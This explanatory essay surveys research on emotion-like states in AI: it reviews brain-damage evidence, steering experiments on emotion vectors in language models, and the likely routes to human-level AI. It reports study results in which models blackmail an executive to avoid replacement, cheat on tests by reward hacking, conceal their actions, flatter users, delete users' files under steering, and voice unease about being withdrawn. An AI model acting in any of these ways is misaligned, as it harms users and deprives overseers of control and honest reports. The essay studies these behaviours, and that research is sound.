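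A more serious weakness is that the case relies on intelligence tests. Patients with ventromedial damage can have normal IQs and still manage their lives badly, so the normal or nearly normal IQs of psychopaths don't show that they do as well at everything else that takes intelligence. A psychopath who solves puzzles easily but never follows a plan through has only part of what a human-level AI would need. It would be more informative to study how well people who are callous but not impulsive manage long projects, as well as how they do on tests.

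### A damaged brain and a different design

Neither group shows what a mind designed without human emotions would be like. A car whose power steering has failed can be harder to turn than a car that never had it, because the rest of its steering was designed for the extra force. Human decision-making may likewise have evolved to work with emotional signals, so it may do badly when they disappear, but a machine could use other signals from the start.

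Brain damage also rarely impairs just one ability. Two of the amygdala patients in the investment study had severe memory loss as well, although leaving them out didn't change the results. If emotion is involved in every part of the brain's thinking, as Pessoa argues, no injury could remove emotion and leave the rest of thinking intact.

The emotional losses are also partial. Patients with ventromedial damage still react when they win or lose money, and psychopaths still want things. Everyone in these studies has some way of telling good from bad, so their successes don't show that intelligence is possible without one.

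Even good decisions by such patients may depend on emotions they used to have. The calm driver on the ice knew not to brake. If he learned that before his injury, fear of skidding may have helped him learn it, and he remembered it after the fear had gone. A machine that never had the fear would have to learn the rule another way, perhaps from its own accidents or from people who had been afraid.

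## Experiments on emotion-like states inside language models

Researchers can find a pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with an emotion, strengthen or weaken it while the model works, and compare the results with those of the unaltered model. This comes much closer than anything possible in a human brain to turning a single emotion down and back up while leaving everything else unchanged.

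In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on emotion-like patterns inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that these patterns affect the model's preferences and how often it cheats or blackmails. Critics accept most of these results but dispute whether the patterns work like emotions.

### Finding an emotion in a network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. An emotion vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to an emotion concept such as "desperate". The direction is a particular pattern of higher and lower numbers.

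The team listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, conveying the emotion without naming it. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. To filter out patterns unrelated to emotion, they also recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues, found the patterns that accounted for half of its variation, and removed them.

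As an invented example, suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers. They average 5 and 3 in stories about desperation and 3 and 2 across all emotions, so the differences are 2 and 1. If neutral dialogues vary almost entirely in the second number, the researchers set the second difference to 0, which leaves 2 and 0. New text then counts as "desperate" to the extent that it raises the first number. Steering means adding to or subtracting from that number while the model runs. In the real experiments, a steering strength of 0.05 meant a change 5% as large as the model's usual activity.

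The vectors respond to more than emotional language. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active just before the model replied, although the rest of the cheerful message was the same. This resembles appraisal, since the activity depended on how dangerous the situation was.

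The vectors are also arranged much as people's emotions are. The main dimension along which they differ correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and another correlated with ratings of how intense it is (0.66). The team was not surprised, because they expected that a simple analysis of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show a similar structure.

Goldenberg and Gross think the consistency of these vectors counts against calling them emotions. In brain-imaging research, activity during fear varies between people and between occasions, with no distinctive pattern common to all cases, so the two psychologists think a stable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept. But an average over 1,200 stories would be stable even if the activity varied greatly from one story to the next, so the method can't show how variable the model's states are.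 The vectors' effects on behaviour are better evidence about whether to call them emotions.

### Changing what the model prefers

The team wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating best known from chess, which was higher the more often the model chose it. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

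Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the descriptions. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors the team tried, those that correlated more strongly with preference also shifted it more.

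Damasio's somatic markers would influence people's choices in a similar way. But the evidence is limited because the steering strength was 0.5, which is very large, and the model only had to name its choice, not do either activity.

### Desperation, calm and misconduct

Two further experiments tested what the model would do under pressure. In the first, it played an email assistant that learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The team used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone in this setting.

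The second experiment tested for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to write a function that added up lists of numbers, including a list of 100,000, faster than any general method could. The numbers in each test list went up in regular steps, so a formula could give their total instantly. A function that checked a few numbers and then applied the formula would pass the tests but give wrong totals for many other lists.

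| Change to the model (strength 0.05) | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the team subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with the model cheating about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it.

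In one transcript without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing the tests and less active once its shortcut had passed. The vector therefore rises naturally in the kind of situation where steering it affects the model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues add that many other internal patterns, some not human-like, probably contribute to blackmail and cheating.

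Knowing that an emotion is unpleasant isn't enough to predict how its vector will change the model's behavior. Adding either "sad" or "happy" made blackmail less common. Subtracting "nervous" made it more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations, as if nervousness had been holding it back. Anger increased blackmail only up to a point. At a strength of 0.025 the rate was near its peak, but at 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, as a furious person might.

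Desperation could also change the model's behaviour without showing in its writing. When the team added the "desperate" vector on the list task, the model cheated every time, but its reasoning stayed composed and methodical. When they subtracted the "calm" vector instead, it cheated just as often but wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone reading only the first transcript would have had no reason to suspect an emotion-like cause, which is partly why Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors directly.

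### Flattery and harshness

Adding the "calm" vector seemed to correct the model's misbehavior in the blackmail and programming experiments. But adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future and said they were scared to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness and waiting to see what happened. Adding "loving" made the model call the paintings a gift and encourage the belief. Subtracting "loving" made it reject the claim more bluntly. Subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user and tell them in capitals to see a psychiatrist immediately.

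Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a balanced emotional profile, like that of a trusted adviser who can disagree warmly, or find a way to separate warmth from flattery. People face a similar trade-off, since someone who hates to upset others may find it hard to give them bad news.

### No sign of a lasting mood

Claude's emotion vectors mostly followed the text it was processing or about to write, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When Claude wrote a story, the vectors tracked the character's emotions and might then return to tracking the assistant's. The model had one set of vectors for whoever was speaking and another for the other party, and it used the same two sets for the assistant, users and fictional characters.

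The team also searched for a more permanent state. They generated dialogues in which speakers hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 options. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The researchers found no good evidence of a lasting state, although the model might store one in a form their methods missed.

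A model can behave consistently without a lasting state because it can use the earlier text at every step. If the second engineer ran on such a model, it might keep returning to the shutdown because the notice was still in that text, and its representation of "desperate" might become active each time. Deleting the notice could then end the agitation at once, whereas a person who lost the letter would still be upset.

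### What post-training changed

To see where the vectors came from, the team compared the model before and after post-training. The vectors seem to come largely from pretraining, but post-training changed how active they were. "Brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" became less active. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (a correlation of 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted the model's general tone.

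The difference was noticeable when the researchers asked the model how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic might withdraw it from service. Before post-training, it answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. Afterwards, it said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence" if it had anything like continuous experience. Post-training made the reply more troubled, which might surprise developers who want a system that accepts replacement. Neither answer shows what the model would do to avoid withdrawal.

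The model's preferences among the 64 activities changed less. They were similar before and after post-training, except that harmful and unsafe tasks became less preferred.

Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that developers should simply punish displays of distress. Such training might leave the internal states in place and teach the model to hide them, and this concealment could spread to other matters. They think adding more examples of people and AI systems coping well with setbacks to the pretraining text may work better, but they did not test this.

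### The same patterns in other models

The original study tested only one company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the first part of that study with two much smaller models that anyone can download, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers used both sets of stories to extract vectors from each model.

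The main dimension again matched human ratings of pleasantness, with a correlation that peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's 0.81. The match for intensity was much weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. The correlation reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's. The match for pleasantness was strongest in Gemma's earlier layers and then faded, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the network.

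A human-like arrangement of emotion concepts is probably common in models that learn from human text. But van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer their models, so their study can't show whether the vectors affect those models' behaviour.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models play the Iowa Gambling Task, the game in which people with ventromedial damage kept returning to the losing decks. Before each game, the model generated a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, and the scene became part of the conversation. The main experiments used four small models, each in three agent designs, with 18 games for each combination.

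In an earlier human study that the researchers used as a guide, happy players improved quickly at the start and sad players more gradually. The models showed no such pattern, and on average, an imagined emotion had no significant effect on how well they chose.

Anger affected behavior in a few combinations of model and design. In a design that kept notes on strategy, the model GPT-oss-20b was less likely to recover from a bad first 20 cards if it had imagined an angry scene. In a simpler design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier but made GPT-oss-20b settle later. With a dozen combinations and several measures, some differences would appear by chance, although chance is unlikely to explain the 11-round difference. None of these effects led consistently to better or worse choices.

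This doesn't contradict the steering results, because Ho and colleagues did not alter or measure emotion vectors. An angry scene at the start of a conversation may have little effect on the model's internal activity 40 cards later, as expected if the vectors mostly follow the current text. Steering changes that activity at every step, so it can have effects that an emotional passage doesn't.

### A pain vector that does not work like pain

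Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors apply equally to everyone in a conversation. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a state that belongs more to the model itself. They wrote 200 sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and half about related things that aren't pain, such as fear or harmless bodily sensations. They then extracted a pain vector in each of 25 openly available models from the difference in the model's activity between the two halves.

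They then gave the models 420 short conversations. Measured in standard deviations from each model's average, the pain vector's activity was 0.43 above average when the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, and 0.60 below average when the user was suffering. The fear vector was more active when the user was suffering (0.38) than when the user mistreated the model (0.16). When users aimed the same insults at themselves, the pain vector's rise above neutral conversations was about half as large, so the wording wasn't the only cause.

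This is the best evidence in these studies of a state tied to the model's own situation. But the vector might represent the pain of whoever speaks next, since the researchers measured it just before the model replied. Threats to shut the model down raised fear more than pain (0.70 against 0.23), which makes sense if the model represents shutdown as a future danger.

An animal in pain will usually try to relieve it. To test for similar behavior in language models, Tagliabue and colleagues first trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to stop claiming that AIs feel nothing whenever they were asked about their states. They then steered the models and had them choose between pairs of buttons with stated effects. The table shows how often the middle-sized model chose the harmful button. The "random" column gives the results of steering with random vectors of the same size.

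| Harmful choice and its alternative | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

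None of these buttons relieved the model's pain. When the researchers offered one that did, with no downside, the steered model pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. They also asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse. On about half of the prompts, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions. Yet it answered factual questions as accurately as it did without steering.

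The pain vector therefore disrupted the model's avoidance of harm without making it seek relief. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the passivity of animals that can't escape pain. That is possible, but an animal that has given up doesn't usually start destroying things. The steering may instead have drawn the model towards whichever option mentioned something bad.

The effect also occurred only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. When users insulted or manipulated the model in conversation without an added vector, it never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. So a vector can closely match the concept of pain, and even respond to mistreatment, without affecting behavior the way pain does.

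### Emotion or situation?

The "desperate" vector poses a similar problem, although the behaviour fits its name better. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people with few options left, so a vector extracted from such stories might represent either an emotion or the situation of having few options left.

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model represents features of its circumstances, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether it could undo an action, and then does what usually comes next in text about such circumstances. On this view, emotion vectors capture some of these features because people describe situations in emotional language, and steering with the vectors changes the model's behavior only where they overlap with those features.

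Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, positive emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions and negative ones made it less likely. But in other episodes, activation of the "desperate" vector rose before the model cheated. Peiris sees a tension between these findings, but they conflict only if all negative emotions should have the same effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 they did not, since nervousness made the model less likely to misbehave and desperation made it more likely. Peiris replies that a theory is hard to disprove if it can be used to explain each result by a different emotion. This is a fair complaint, but it applies equally to explaining each result by a different situation.

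In another episode, the model was trying to prove something that had no proof. "Desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented the result, which was wrong. Peiris finds the satisfaction odd because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers, since the feeling depends on what they believe.

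Peiris also argues that if desperation were driving the model, adding it should have made the model sound desperate. This assumes that an emotion always shows, but a desperate person can keep a steady voice. Peiris suggests that calming a model might change only its tone, but in Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, calming the model reduced both cheating and blackmail.

The strongest part of the argument concerns two episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one it got round a restriction with code that erased itself, and in the other it widened a margin of error to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a method that finds patterns in a model's activity without starting from a list of emotions, and found patterns related to concealment and strategic manipulation. The report gives no emotion-vector readings for either episode.

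Peiris proposes taking those readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment patterns were strongly active, something other than the emotions those vectors cover would be driving the concealment. If the vectors changed in step with the patterns, that would support the emotional interpretation. For the cheating episodes, Peiris suggests checking whether patterns related to cheating appear before "desperate" rises, which would make desperation less likely to be the cause. Peiris notes that Anthropic may already have these results.

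### When a task goes badly

An experiment by Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (November 2026) comes close to testing the two readings in another way. In *Breaking Bad*, they had three models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, that were going well or badly. The stories avoided emotional words and contained no cheating. The difference in the models' activity between the two kinds of story gave a vector for a task going badly.

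The vector responded to failure rather than to numbers in general. When the researchers told the models how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken, the vector's activity rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds.

The researchers then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests and told them not to alter the tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, the vector's activity rose over the ten turns before the model cheated by editing a test, then fell sharply. But the activity reached the same level at some point in 73% of the runs without cheating, so the state seems to make cheating more likely without triggering it at a fixed threshold.

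To separate emotion from circumstance, the researchers split the vector into a "mood" part, which they could reproduce by combining 53 emotion vectors, and a "task" part, which was the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and subtracted each in turn while the Qwen model did a task on which it cheated 97% of the time without steering.

| What the researchers subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
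| Nothing | 97% |
| "Nostalgia", as a comparison | 83% |
| A vector for impossible tasks | 80% |
| The task part | 70% |
| "Desperation" | 64% |
| The whole "going badly" vector | 39% |
| The mood part | 33% |

The mood part had a much larger effect than the task part, which favours the emotional reading. If emotion vectors were only a weak proxy for the situation, the task part should have mattered more. The mood part also had a larger effect than desperation alone, so the relevant state may be a blend that includes shame, frustration and feeling overwhelmed.

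The result isn't decisive, however. The 53 emotion vectors also came from text about people in particular situations, so the mood part may contain plenty of information about circumstances. The task part may contain material unrelated to the task, which would dilute its effect. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before cheating, so ordinary changes in this state probably explain only part of ordinary cheating.

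The results were less clear in the other two models. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could raise or lower cheating on the contradictory programming tasks, but it made no difference on a business task whose instructions left it unclear whether opening a competitor's file was forbidden. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase it. The vector was also about as active in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it cheated.

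The experiment also bears on whether intelligence needs something like distress. In Qwen, subtracting the desperation vector at a strength of 0.25 barely changed scores on general ability tests. At 0.5, the model stopped cheating altogether, but the subtraction also interfered with its recognition of failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it reported that a failing test had passed.

In this model, a state that resembles distress overlaps with the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. An intervention that large could disturb many things, so the overlap may be smaller than it looks. A system with a different design might also manage without the missing state, for example by counting failed tests, and the same caveat applies to the evidence from brain damage.

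### What an emotion would have to change

Even if the vectors represent emotions, they might do too little to count as emotions themselves. Goldenberg and Gross argue that fear changes more than what a person says. It also narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat, affects what the person remembers and creates an urge to get away, and these changes last until the episode is over. They point out that Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured the model's output. In their view, the vectors shift that output as any other feature of the context would, without changing how the network processes information.

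The last claim is too strong. The network's structure is fixed, but the activity each layer receives determines which earlier words that layer draws on. By changing that activity, steering could narrow a model's attention, and researchers could measure whether it does.

Some results already suggest that emotion-like states change how models work. According to Peiris, emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview affected how much the model deliberated before acting, which is a rough counterpart of decision speed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that moderate steering changed Qwen's persistence. When they reduced the "going badly" vector, the model kept submitting honest fixes for longer, even though it still recognised that the tests were contradictory. It gave up on honest fixes sooner when they increased the vector. Since the model's understanding of the problem stayed the same, this looks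 like a change in motivation.

Researchers lack evidence that one state does several of these things together and keeps doing them. They could add "afraid" for a few hundred tokens, stop, and see whether the model still attends more to threats and decides faster. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model has emotions if its states reorganised processing in this sustained way, even if it had no body.

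Stories that vary emotion and situation independently would help separate the two. Desperation usually goes with having no options, but a story can describe someone who has no options and is calm, or someone who panics with several good options left. Researchers could use such stories to extract one vector for the emotion and another for the circumstances, then steer the model with each at strengths that occur naturally. If the emotion vector raised cheating even when the model had an honest way forward, that would count against the situational reading. If only the circumstances affected cheating, it would be misleading to name the vector "desperate".

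Zare asks for more than a single emotional episode, because human emotions also build up into character, as when repeated slights make someone resentful or repeated danger makes someone brave. Zare argues that this requires three things current language models lack: a stake in their own condition, a past that changes how they respond, and a model of themselves that ties this past to lasting values. An agent that stops when its battery is empty has a stake in its condition, whereas a language model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying the battery is low. A log of old conversations isn't enough if the system merely reads it as more text.

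Many agents now keep notes and run for weeks, which will make this difference harder to judge from the outside. The engineering firm could test it by cancelling the shutdown, deleting every record of the notice and assigning both systems new work under the same manager. A person would probably still be wary a month later. A language model whose weights had not changed since the notice would retain no trace of it and have no reason to be wary, but one that had kept learning from its experience might still treat the manager differently.

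## Which kind of human-level AI comes first

Whether the first human-level AI would still be wary of that manager a month later depends on how developers build it. They might copy a human brain, write a learning system that works on the brain's principles, train a network on human text, or reward a network for getting results. The system's emotional profile would have a different source on each route. The leading systems of December 2026 are trained with both human text and rewards for results, so much of the disagreement is about which of the two will shape them more as training grows.

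### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain and running it as a program. A good enough copy would have that person's emotions along with their memories and skills. If a firm told an emulated engineer that it would be shut down, the emulation would probably react much as the original engineer would to a terminal diagnosis.

The copy would have to be very accurate, though. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, divides the work into scanning, which records how the neurons connect, and finding the rules by which neurons respond and change. Researchers understand the responses that take milliseconds or seconds fairly well. They know much less about the changes that take hours or days, which depend on hormones, sleep and stress, and most simulations leave them out. An emulated engineer without those changes might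 be frightened by the notice and forget it by the afternoon. If programmers included them but got the rules slightly wrong, the emulation might be recognisably the same person but with different moods and a different personality, like someone on long-term medication.

Brain emulation had not got far by late 2026. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May, scientists think they could fully emulate a fruit fly's 140,000-neuron brain in three to eight years. They expect emulating a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, to take a few decades. The start-up Eon Systems says it has already connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But nobody has yet mapped all the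 connections in a mouse's brain.

In September, videos of simulated fly brains playing video games spread on social media. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensing to moving. The best-known one relied on heavy training on a single song and made little use of the simulated fly's visual input.

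Maximilian Schons, who led a report on the state of brain emulation, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that readers may live to see a human brain run on a computer, probably within a few decades. He has guessed that this will happen in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars.

Even then, few firms would want to employ one, because of the expense. The 2026 analysis estimates that running an emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Better AI might bring the date forward, but some steps involve growing neurons in a laboratory and slicing tissue, which take months even with better planning. An emulation is therefore very unlikely to be the first human-level AI, although it would be the most human-like.

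### A learning system built like a brain

Byrnes expects developers to reproduce the brain's main methods of learning without copying anyone's brain. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, last revised in 2024, he compares this to the invention of the aeroplane. The Wright brothers took many ideas from large soaring birds but left out the flapping. Byrnes thinks AI developers will likewise leave out whatever they can, which might include much of human emotion.

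An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his theory, which divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, made up mostly of the cortex and a few other regions, starts out able to do very little and gradually builds a model of the world. A steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem contains mostly fixed rules about what is rewarding. Squirrels and people have learning systems built in much the same way. But a young squirrel pays special attention to acorns and so learns to bury nuts, while a child pays special attention to faces and voices and so learns to deceive other people.

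In a machine of this kind, programmers would write the steering rules as a reward function. The bridge firm might reward its system for sound designs and for learning something new. The system would then have a form of curiosity, but a colleague's good mood would not reward it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives the extreme case of the game-playing program MuZero. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He expects brain-like AI to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default, even though it learns as people do.

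There are two reasons to expect a more human-like AI. If engineers copy the computations behind human thought, comparisons with people will predict the AI's behaviour better than they would an arbitrary program's. Some drives may also be hard to leave out. A learner seldom finds out straight away whether it has done something useful, so a system with no curiosity might never discover much. Social drives might matter for learning too, since children learn to talk by attending to the people around them.

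That last argument has become weaker, because language models write fluently without wanting anyone's attention. They needed far more language than any child hears, so an interest in people might still make learning more efficient. But that interest would not have to include sympathy, and a firm that wants an AI to design better bridges has no reason to give it a desire for revenge. A brain-like system built for work would probably be curious and perhaps sociable, but without the other human emotions.

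Nobody has built such a system. Byrnes expects a superintelligent one in 5 to 25 years, but says it might take more or less time. The nearest commercial projects share some of the brain's main features, though they don't set out to copy it. David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver thinks language models are limited because they are built on human knowledge. He wants agents that use an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions and that keep adapting for months or years. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors had valued the company at $5 billion by September 2026.

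Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab with a similar aim. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. If either company built the first human-level AI, that AI might draw very little on human writing, and which emotions it had, if any, would depend heavily on what its developers chose to reward.

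### Learning from human text

A language model doesn't need any reward to behave like a frightened or jealous person. Pretraining adjusts it to continue text the way its training data does, so after thousands of scenes with slammed doors, it will write a slammed door into the next such scene. A child who sees someone slam a door, by contrast, will copy it only if the child has some reason to. Byrnes calls this effect of pretraining "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in biology resembles it.

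This is how a machine with no childhood, body or rivals can learn to respond to an insult as a person would, and probably how Claude got most of its emotion vectors. But the text contains many characters with different temperaments, including patient nurses, sulking teenagers and film robots that fight their own shutdown. Post-training favours one character, usually a helpful assistant, without deleting the others. When the shutdown notice arrives, a model might plead, make a joke or hand over its files, depending on which character the situation calls up. Its temperament could therefore be much less settled than any one person's, even though its range of responses would be human.

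This route has progressed furthest of the four. The strongest public models in December 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all began by learning to predict text.

### Rewards for results

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, whether or not it is human-like. Silver's program AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing against itself, and strong human players found some of its moves surprising.

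How far such training pulls a model away from human habits depends partly on how much those habits cost it. Suppose a text-trained model reasons in ordinary English 99% of the time and in an odd shorthand 1% of the time. Reasoning in English, it passes 60% of the firm's design checks, and with the shorthand it passes 70%. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the text-trained model. In the simplest case, where the model only has to choose between the two styles, the best balance is

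new odds of shorthand = old odds × e^(*d*/β)

Here *d* is the difference in average reward, which is 0.1 if a pass is worth 1, and β is the strength of the penalty. The old odds are 1 to 99. All the figures are invented.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Odds multiply by | Share of shorthand after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The model still sounds like a person nearly all the time under a strong penalty, but when the penalty is weak, a modest advantage is enough for the shorthand to replace English almost completely. If the two styles passed equally often, *d* would be 0 and the shorthand would stay at 1% whatever the penalty.

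The same reasoning applies to emotional habits. A model that politely regrets its mistakes can keep doing so, because the regret doesn't reduce its reward. A habit of panicking and making errors should disappear. But if desperation leads a model to cheat and the cheating passes the test, training will reward the desperation too. Rewarding results can therefore strengthen human-like patterns as well as remove them. The formula also simplifies real training, where one circuit may serve several habits, so changing one habit can change the others.

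By late 2026 this kind of training was standard for the leading models, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture central to the theory of computation.

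Performance elsewhere is uneven. In a test of seven chatbots that NPR reported on in November, 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. People can solve all the puzzles in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published.

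People disagree about whether this already counts as human-level. Chen and colleagues thought so at the start of the year. Byrnes proposes a much harder test, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. He wrote that language models fell "comically short" of this, though he was judging earlier models, and very few capable people could pass the test either. Today's systems are far ahead of a single capable person in some areas and still unreliable in others that most people find easy. They are close enough that the first human-level AI will probably be developed from them, unless progress on these weaknesses stalls.

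Byrnes has argued that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation and can't really work things out beyond what people already know. The proofs of November 2026 are strong evidence against the second claim. They also make the first less plausible, because no model could have imitated a proof that nobody had written. Reinforcement learning probably supplied part of the ability to find these proofs. If so, it does more than slightly adjust a system already shaped by text, and its effect on emotion-like states matters more than it did when chatbots were used mainly for conversation.

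### Outbursts and self-reproach

The behaviour of systems in use offers some clues about which influence is stronger. The most famous episode of human-looking behaviour involved a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. The model was far weaker than today's, and its outbursts closely resembled scenes from fiction about unstable lovers and rebellious machines.

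Later cases more often involved failure. In the summer of 2025, users posted transcripts in which Google's Gemini couldn't fix a program and repeatedly called itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on Gemini at Google, called this a looping bug. That may explain the repetition, since a model that has just written one self-reproach is more likely to write another, but it doesn't explain why Gemini repeated self-reproach instead of, say, file names. The self-reproach most likely came from training text by programmers who had also struggled to fix their programs.

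Developers have also reported such behaviour. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described apparent distress when users persistently asked for harmful content. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 described "answer thrashing", in which the model, during training, would work out one answer to a problem but keep writing a different one, while its reasoning grew more and more agitated. In one example, training had apparently rewarded the wrong answer.

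Answer thrashing is especially informative because both reinforcement learning and human influence seem to contribute to it. The reward pulled the model towards an answer that its own calculation contradicted. The language of exasperation must have come from people, because no reward for correct answers would teach it. In this case reinforcement learning produced a conflict, and the model responded in a human way, so the training had not replaced the human pattern.

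### Strange reasoning and a reluctant model

Other episodes look much less human. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research published transcripts of a reasoning model's private working, the text it writes before it answers. Some passages repeated words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "vantage" where they made no ordinary sense. This is roughly what we would expect from the shorthand example. If training scores only the final result, nothing keeps the working readable, and words can drift from their usual meanings.

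The strange wording is evidence that reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons, or at least how it writes its reasoning down. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because a model's writing could become strange while its emotion-like states stay the same, just as a doctor with illegible notes can still worry about patients in the usual way. Researchers would have to measure those states during such passages to find out whether they had changed too.

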